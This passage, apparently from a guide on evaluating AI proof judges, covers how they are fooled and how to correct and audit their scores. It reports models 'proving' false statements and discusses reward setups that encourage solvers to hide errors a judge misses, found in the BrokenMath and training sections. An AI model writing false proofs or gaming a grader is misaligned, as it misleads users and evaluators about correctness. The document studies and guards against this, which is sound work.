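One way to get plausible wrong proofs is to ask a model to prove something false. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) collected more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions and had GPT-5-mini, given the solutions, turn them into plausible false statements. An IMO medallist then improved the wording and discarded the poor ones, leaving 504. For example, the USAMO problem discussed earlier asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that all its roots are real.

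GPT-5 did best of the ten models, but it "proved" 29.0% of the false statements. The worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, "proved" 70.2%. On the 321 proof problems, GPT-5's rate was 38.9%. It was 21.5% on problems whose original version GPT-5 could solve and 47.7% on the others. Telling the models to check the statement first helped, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34.1 percentage points. Models newer than these 2025 ones may do better.

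Petrov and colleagues also tested whether models could avoid false proofs by judging their own work. Qwen3-4B wrote four responses to each statement, compared them in pairs and kept the winner. This lowered its rate of false proofs from 55.6% to 50.2%. A perfect judge, choosing an honest response whenever the four included one, would have lowered it to about 43%. For the larger Qwen3-235B, the same procedure lowered the rate from 65.1% to 56.5%, which was also far from the best possible result.

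Petrov and colleagues conclude that AI judges often prefer false proofs to truthful answers. Both models did so in many individual choices, but they still did better than random selection would have. Each model also judged its own responses, so it may have missed errors that another judge would catch.

An evaluator can test any judge with these proofs of false statements. Every such proof is wrong, so accepting one is always an error and no expert has to grade them. However, a judge may reject a proof because it recognises that the statement is false, so a rejection is weak evidence that the judge can find errors in proofs of true theorems.

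### Choosing the proof with the highest score

A judge's mistakes matter more when somebody uses its scores to choose between proofs. Suppose a judge passes 5% of flawed proofs, and a solver makes 16 attempts at a problem it can't solve. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. Anyone who keeps an attempt that passes will therefore end up with a wrong proof for more than half of such problems.

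Despite this risk, a good judge can be very useful for choosing between contest proofs. In the earlier experiment with 16 proofs of each problem, the proofs ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 points out of 7, about half a point below the best possible average of 4.62, even though the same model had written the proofs.

The pass-or-fail judge's much lower average, 2.48, is weak evidence that polish fooled it. Such a judge can't rank the proofs it passes, and it may also discard a good one. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the experts and the judge with the finer scale both gave a proof for an IMO 2025 problem a 6. The pass-or-fail judge rejected the proof over one incorrect inequality and one false side claim.

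Ma and colleagues also tried choosing proofs by pairwise comparison. Some versions began to choose worse proofs as the number of candidates grew, which can happen when the extra candidates contain more errors that the judge misses. ProofGrader's choices did not get worse with up to 16 candidates. But nobody had trained the solver to earn high grades from ProofGrader, and such training is a much harder test of a judge.

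### Training a solver against a judge

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned high scores. As a simplified model, suppose that after each round of training, the solver writes each kind of proof in proportion to how many of that kind the judge passed in the last round. Out of 100 proofs:

| | Correct | Obvious error | Subtle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written in round 1 | 10 | 60 | 30 |
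| Judge's pass rate | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Passed in round 1 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Written in round 2 | 38 | 0 | 62 |
| Passed in round 2 | 34 | 0 | 31 |

The share of the solver's proofs that are correct rises from 10% to 38%, but the judge's pass rate rises from 24% to 65%, which exaggerates the improvement. The judge hasn't changed, but its false acceptance rate rises from 17% to 50% because the remaining flawed proofs are the ones that are hard for it to detect. An evaluator who measured the judge's error rate on first-round proofs would badly underestimate its error rate on second-round proofs.

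In this model, a kind of proof that starts with share s and passes at rate a has a share proportional to s × aᵗ after t rounds. Correct proofs will eventually outnumber the subtle errors in the table because they pass more often. But if the judge passes some rare kind of error 95% of the time, that error will gain on correct proofs every round and, with enough training, take over. On problems the solver can't solve, there are no correct proofs, so training can only reward errors.

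In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a judge on proofs that experts had scored as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). They rewarded the judge only for giving the right score, so it could earn the reward for failing a flawed proof even if it invented the error. They therefore trained a second model to check whether the errors the judge reported were real and justified the score. The average quality of the judge's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. The second model was also used to measure this quality, so the figure isn't an independent test.

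The solver had to assess its own proof as well as write it. Leaving aside a check on the format, its reward was

0.76 × (judge's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment).

The self-assessment scored well if it matched the judge's score and gave a sound explanation. Here are the rewards for a completely wrong proof, assuming that the explanation gets full marks:

| | Judge finds the error | Judge misses the error |
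|---|---|---|
| Solver admits the error | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Solver claims the proof is correct | 0 | 1 |

Admitting the error earns more reward on average than hiding it only if the judge would find it more than half the time. Changing the weights 0.76 and 0.24 doesn't move this threshold, because the self-assessment earns its reward by matching the judge. The safeguard therefore encourages hiding errors that the judge usually misses.

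Shao and colleagues also kept retraining the judge on the solver's new proofs. The judge analysed each proof many times, and the checking process confirmed or dismissed the errors the judge reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real error, the proof was labelled correct. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no figures. If the judge misses an error in every analysis, the proof is still labelled correct, and the judge then learns to accept that error.

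The final system could revise its proofs until one passed all 64 of its own checks. Experts then graded the best proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam, where it scored 118 out of 120. This is good evidence that the training produced better proofs and not just higher scores from the judge. A comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is less convincing, because DeepSeek's own judge graded all the proofs.

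Qu and colleagues used one judge for training and another for evaluation. Their small model, QED-Nano, first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. It then trained on scores from GPT-OSS-20B, which graded its proofs using a marking scheme for each problem. Gemini 3 Pro graded the final proofs:

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
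| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After training on the judge's scores | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Using a different judge helps because a trick that works on GPT-OSS-20B may not work on Gemini, but the two judges weren't completely independent, since Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the marking schemes used in training. The rise in short-answer scores is more reassuring because those problems have known answers, so the solver couldn't have gained 10 points there by fooling a proof judge. However, training on the judge's scores added almost 12 points on ProofBench but hardly any on IMO-ProofBench, possibly because the solver got better at earning partial credit, which is mostly unavailable on IMO-ProofBench's four-level scale.

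An experienced member of the team also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence that the solver had learned to exploit the Gemini judge. Gemini's scores were occasionally slightly too high, but the only large disagreement was over a proof for Problem 2 of IMO 2025, which Gemini had greatly overscored. The human evaluator rejected its long calculation because of an algebraic error and too many gaps. Qu and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate exploitation, because other models often tried similar approaches. But even without deliberate exploitation, training will favour wrong proofs that contain long calculations if the judge can't follow them reliably. Developers should therefore have experts grade a random sample of high-scoring proofs throughout training, since those are the proofs that training rewards.

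### A paired test

Most of this evidence can't separate the effect of polish from the effect of a difficult error, because the polished proofs and the plain ones contain different mathematics. An evaluator can separate them by giving the judge several versions of the same proof. The test needs about 100 problems like those that the judge will grade, with a correct proof of each, and has four steps:

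1. Make a broken copy of each proof by changing one step so that the argument no longer proves the theorem. Good models for these changes are errors that real solvers make, such as omitting a case or applying a theorem without one of its conditions.
2. Write a plain and a polished version of both the sound proof and the broken one. The polished versions can have smoother prose, headings and numbered lemmas, but must make the same claims and give the same reasons.
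3. Have an expert confirm that both broken versions contain the same error and that both sound versions are correct. This matters most if an AI model does the rewriting, because it may repair the error without saying so.
4. Have the judge grade all four versions in separate calls, with the same instructions and materials.

For the theorem about 24, the two-lemma proof at the start of this section is the polished broken version, and the earlier paragraph with the same error is the plain broken version. The sound polished version would prove in Lemma 1 that 8 divides the product and in Lemma 2 that 3 divides it.

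The main result is the difference in false acceptance between the plain and polished versions of the broken proofs. Suppose the judge gives these verdicts on 100 pairs:

| | Polished version passes | Polished version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version passes | 6 | 6 |
| Plain version fails | 14 | 74 |

The judge passes 12 of 100 plain versions and 20 of their 100 polished counterparts, so polishing appears to raise false acceptance by 8 points. Only the 20 pairs with different verdicts provide evidence of an effect. The judge passes only the polished version in 14 of them and only the plain version in the other 6. If polish made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time, so this result isn't convincing. With 200 pairs, the same pattern would be a split of 28 to 12, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.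 Grading every plain version twice will also show how often the judge changes its verdict on an identical proof.

The pass rate for sound proofs helps explain any difference. Suppose polishing also raises that rate from 80% to 88%. Balanced accuracy is then 84% for both styles, so the judge has become more lenient but is no worse at telling sound proofs from broken ones. If the rate stays at 80%, balanced accuracy falls to 80%, and polish has made the judge less accurate.

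The evaluator can change one feature at a time to find out which ones affect the grade. One version improves only the prose, another adds only the headings and lemmas, and a third leaves the proof untouched but names a famous author. The third version adds no citations to the proof, because a citation is part of the argument and the grader should check it.

The same test works for human graders, except that each person should see only one version of each proof, chosen at random. Someone who finds the error in one version will recognise it in the next.

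If polish does raise false acceptance, the evaluator can try rewriting every proof in a standard format before grading, as MathArena did for USAMO 2026, and then repeat the test on the rewritten proofs. The evaluator should also check that the rewriting hasn't repaired any of the broken proofs, since a repaired proof no longer tests whether the judge catches errors.

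## Correcting and reporting scores from an imperfect judge

Every AI judge passes some flawed proofs and fails some correct ones, so its pass rate is usually a biased estimate of the share that experts would pass. An evaluator who knows roughly how often the judge makes each mistake can correct the pass rate for a whole collection of proofs, but the correction doesn't show which verdicts were wrong.

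### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

Let π be the share of proofs that experts would pass. The judge passes a share s of those proofs and a share f of the flawed ones, so its pass rate is

p = s·π + f·(1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

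The results for GPT-5.2 Pro on QEDBench, the collection of university-level proofs, provide the numbers for an example. It passed 74.1% of proofs, experts passed 67.7%, and its false acceptance rate was 38%. Therefore

s = (0.741 − 0.38 × 0.323) / 0.677 ≈ 0.913.

Suppose the same judge passes 60% of a new solver's proofs. The corrected estimate is

π = (0.60 − 0.38) / (0.913 − 0.38) ≈ 0.41.

So experts would probably pass about 41%, if the judge's error rates are the same for the new solver. Because s − f is only 0.533, a one-point change in the judge's pass rate changes the estimate by 1.9 points. With Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient judge on QEDBench, the same change would shift the estimate by more than 4 points. If the judge passed only 30% of the new solver's proofs, the estimate would be negative, which would mean that the error rates don't apply to the new proofs or that the sample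 was too small.

As Lee and colleagues explain, a judge's raw pass rate is too high when few proofs are correct and too low when nearly all are. It equals the true pass rate π when π = f / (f + 1 − s), because the judge then wrongly passes as many proofs as it wrongly fails. This balance point is 81% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 76% for DeepSeek-V3. The true pass rate on QEDBench was closer to DeepSeek's balance point, which helps explain why DeepSeek's raw pass rate (72.2%) was the closest to the experts'. If only 20% of the proofs had been correct, both judges would have passed about 49%.

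### How much to trust a single pass

The same quantities give the probability that a proof is correct if the judge passed it:

s·π / [s·π + f·(1 − π)].

The table compares GPT-5.2 Pro with Grayzel's panel of three cheap judges, which accepts a proof only if all three pass it. The panel passed 77.7% of the correct proofs and 6.8% of the flawed ones.

| Share of proofs that are correct | GPT-5.2 Pro's passes that are correct | Unanimous panel's passes that are correct |
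|---|---|---|
| 67.7% | 83% | 96% |
| 50% | 71% | 92% |
| 20% | 38% | 74% |
| 5% | 11% | 38% |

With either judge, a proof that passes is much less likely to be correct when correct proofs are rare. On problems where only one attempt in 20 succeeds, most of the proofs that either judge passed would be wrong. The columns don't show which judge is better, because the panel graded contest proofs with reference solutions.

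### When borrowed error rates mislead

All these figures are calculated from published rates, and a new solver may make errors that are harder to spot. If GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 50% of the new solver's flawed proofs instead of 38%, a pass rate of 60% would imply that 24% of the solver's proofs were correct. If it accepted 30%, the same pass rate would imply that 49% were correct.

The judge's error rates also depend on its instructions. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro the stricter course-specific rubric, its false acceptance rate fell to 34.4% and its false rejection rate rose to 11%. An evaluator who used those rates by mistake would correct the 60% to 47% instead of 41%.

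Comparisons between solvers are especially unreliable when the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose two solvers each get 41% of their proofs right, but the judge accepts 38% of one solver's flawed proofs and 48% of the other's. It will pass 60% of the first solver's proofs and 66% of the second's. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates for the first solver widens this false gap from 6 points to 11.

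Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two AI judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam-style questions. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but in the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (s − f = 0.09) than Qwen's (s − f = 0.38).

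Measuring s − f separately for each solver would have revealed that problem. In mathematics, however, the same check showed no clear difference between the models, and the shared correction still turned a near tie into an apparent 9-point lead for Qwen. Fiedler used short exam questions, so the errors may differ in size for proofs, but they arise in the same way because they come from dividing by s − f.

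### Drawing an audit sample

An audit, in which experts grade a random sample of the proofs the evaluator wants to report on, is a better source of error rates. The experts shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, and the organisers shouldn't replace a sampled proof because it is tedious to read.

Choosing at random which items humans grade protects the result even if the judge is bad. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests this in simulations, including one in which all the judges fail together on about 8% of the items. The intervals remained valid because the audits were random. Worse judges only increase the number of human grades needed. The method also lets an evaluator check results as they arrive and stop once the interval is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking and stops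 when the result looks good.

For a simple random sample, the number of grades needed for a margin of error E is at most 1.96² × 0.25 / E²:

| Margin of error (95%) | Grades needed, very large collection | Grades needed, collection of 1,000 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 88 |
| ±5 points | 384 | 278 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 516 |

Estimating the false acceptance rate takes more work, because only flawed proofs count towards it. To measure a rate of about 10% to within 5 points, experts need to find and grade about 140 flawed proofs. Even if experts grade 100 randomly chosen proofs that the judge passed and find no flaws, up to 3% of all the proofs it passed could still be flawed.

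Stratifying the sample, which means drawing a set number of proofs from each group, makes it more precise. Suppose a judge passed 600 of 1,000 proofs. The evaluator draws 60 of the passes and 40 of the fails, and experts pass 38 and 4 of them. The estimate is

0.6 × 38/60 + 0.4 × 4/40 = 42%,

with a margin of about 8 points. A simple random sample of 100 would have a margin of about 10, because it might include too many passes or too many fails by chance.

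The sample should also cover as many problems as possible, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. An easy way to do this is to sort the proofs by verdict and then by problem, pick one of the first ten at random, and take every tenth proof after it.

In the example, auditing more heavily where the judge is expected to be unreliable would barely reduce the margin, even with the best division of 100 grades, which is about 71 passes and 29 fails. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates that varying the sampling rate between groups saves up to about 13% of the human grades when the judge predicts them well in one group and badly in another, and about 2% when the difference between the groups is moderate.

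Using the judge's own confidence to decide which answers people should check is risky. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tried this on 19 question-answering systems. Compared with sampling each group of answers in proportion to its size, using confidence halved the mean squared error for one system but raised it by 72% for another. For the second system, the scorer rated its top group of answers as almost certainly correct, so the rule cut that group's audit from 25 answers to 5. People had accepted only 77% of the answers in that group. An AI judge that confidently passes polished but wrong proofs could cause the same problem.

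### Combining a few expert grades with many AI verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses the audit to measure how far the judge's pass rate exceeds the experts', then subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the whole collection. Suppose the evaluator in the last example had drawn 100 proofs without stratifying and happened to get 66 that the judge passed and 34 that it failed. Experts pass 42 of the 66 and 3 of the 34, or 45% overall. The judge's pass rate in the audit was therefore 66 − 45 = 21 points too high. Its pass rate on all 1,000 proofs was 60%, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 21 = 39%.

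This overcorrects. The sample had 6 points too many passes, and the method lowered the experts' 45% by the full 6 points, as if every pass were a correct proof and every fail a flawed one. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a factor λ chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible:

estimate = experts' pass rate in the audit + λ × (judge's pass rate overall − judge's pass rate in the audit).

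Here the best λ is about 42/66 − 3/34 ≈ 0.55, the experts' pass rate on proofs the judge passed minus their pass rate on proofs it failed. The estimate is then 45 + 0.55 × (60 − 66) ≈ 42%. Weighting the two pass rates by the true sizes of their groups gives the same answer.

Here are the approximate margins of error for 100 randomly chosen expert grades, if the judge has GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates and 41% of the 1,000 proofs are correct:

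| Method | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| Experts' pass rate alone | ±10 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±9 points |
| PPI++, or weighting by verdict | ±8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the same 100 proofs | ±15 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than an estimate that ignores the AI judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it remains unbiased when the expert-graded proofs come from a collection with a different pass rate, provided that s and f are the same in both. PPI++ is better when experts have graded a random sample of the solver's own proofs. Rogan–Gladen is for evaluators who have only error rates measured elsewhere and good reason to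 think those rates still apply.

Lee and colleagues also work out when Rogan–Gladen is more precise than using the same number of expert grades directly on the new proofs. To meet this standard, a judge that is equally accurate on correct and flawed proofs must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, when half the proofs are correct. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

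The better the AI judge's verdicts predict the experts' grades, the fewer expert grades are needed. Kim shows that if n expert grades would be enough without a judge, at least n × (1 − ρ²) are still needed with one, where ρ is the correlation between the experts' grades and the best prediction of them from the judge's. For the judge in the table, ρ² is about 0.29, so at least about 71 expert grades are needed where 100 would be enough without it. A judge with only 5% errors of each kind would reduce that minimum to about 20. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human grades needed, and in practice the reduction was smaller.

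More elaborate methods may not be worth the effort. Liu and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by the judge's score and sampled proportionally from each. After that, the best possible linear correction lowered the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They recommend starting with that sample and the weighted average of the human grades. Fewer groups are better for a small audit, because ten groups per category sometimes left only two human grades in a group.

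None of these methods corrects the experts' own mistakes.

### What to disclose

A reader should be able to tell what the judge did and recalculate the result. A report of the stratified audit above might read:

> The judge passed 600 of 1,000 proofs (20 attempts at each of 50 problems). Two experts, who had not seen its verdicts, independently graded a random sample of 60 proofs it had passed and 40 it had failed, then resolved their disagreements. They passed 38 of the 60 and 4 of the 40. We estimate that 42% of the 1,000 proofs are correct (95% interval 34% to 50%). The interval accounts for the random selection of proofs for the experts to grade, but not for variation between runs of the judge or errors by the experts.

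The report should also give these details:

| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Judge's exact version, date, provider and reasoning setting | Grayzel used a changing pool of providers for the open models, which may have added to the variation between runs |
| Full prompt, and any reference solution or marking scheme | Error rates measured with one set of materials may not apply to another |
| Scale and pass mark | The same scores give different pass rates at different cut-offs |
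| Agreement between the experts before discussion | It shows how reliable the grades behind the correction are |
| Counts of false acceptances and false rejections for each solver | Readers can check whether shared error rates are reasonable |
| Number of runs, and which one the results come from | A single run may be unusually good or bad |
| Treatment of empty or unreadable answers | GPT-5.2 Pro gave up to half marks to solutions that contained only an error message |

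The last example comes from Gonzalez and colleagues, whose experts gave those solutions zero. A simple program could remove them before grading.

If the claim extends to problems outside the collection, intervals should also account for having several proofs of the same problem, by resampling whole problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a useful model from another field. Its researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments by different reviewers were similar, estimated its error rates from 164 pairs, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs. They resampled whole papers, included the uncertainty in the error rates, and stated that they assumed the same rates for all the pairs.

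If the judge has a low s − f, or its error rates differ between solvers, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the correction that gives the most favourable result.

### How much human review each use needs

A developer comparing versions of one model can often rely on raw AI scores, because a wrong choice does little harm and later tests may reveal it. Experts should still audit a small sample whenever the model changes substantially, especially after it has been trained to earn higher scores from the judge.

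A published ranking needs an audit of every solver. With 100 stratified grades per solver and error rates like GPT-5.2 Pro's, the difference between two solvers has a margin of error of about 12 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 530 grades per solver, though fewer may be enough if the audit compares the solvers' attempts at the same problems. Most evaluators can't afford this, so they should report solvers with close scores as tied.

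When students are being graded, a person needs to read every proof, because individual marks can be wrong even when the class average is correct. If 60 of 100 students wrote correct proofs, a judge with GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates would fail about 5 of those 60 and pass about 15 of the other 40. Gonzalez and colleagues argue against using AI judges for high-stakes educational decisions without expert oversight, transparent rubrics and calibration against human grades. An AI judge can still flag possible errors for the teacher to check.

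Accepting a new theorem needs the most review. Auditing other proofs can't settle whether this one is correct, and correct proofs of open problems may be so rare that most of the proofs a judge passes are wrong. AI judges can find errors before a specialist spends weeks on the paper. If they find none, a specialist still has to work through the whole argument or, if a computer has checked the proof, read the formal statement and definitions.
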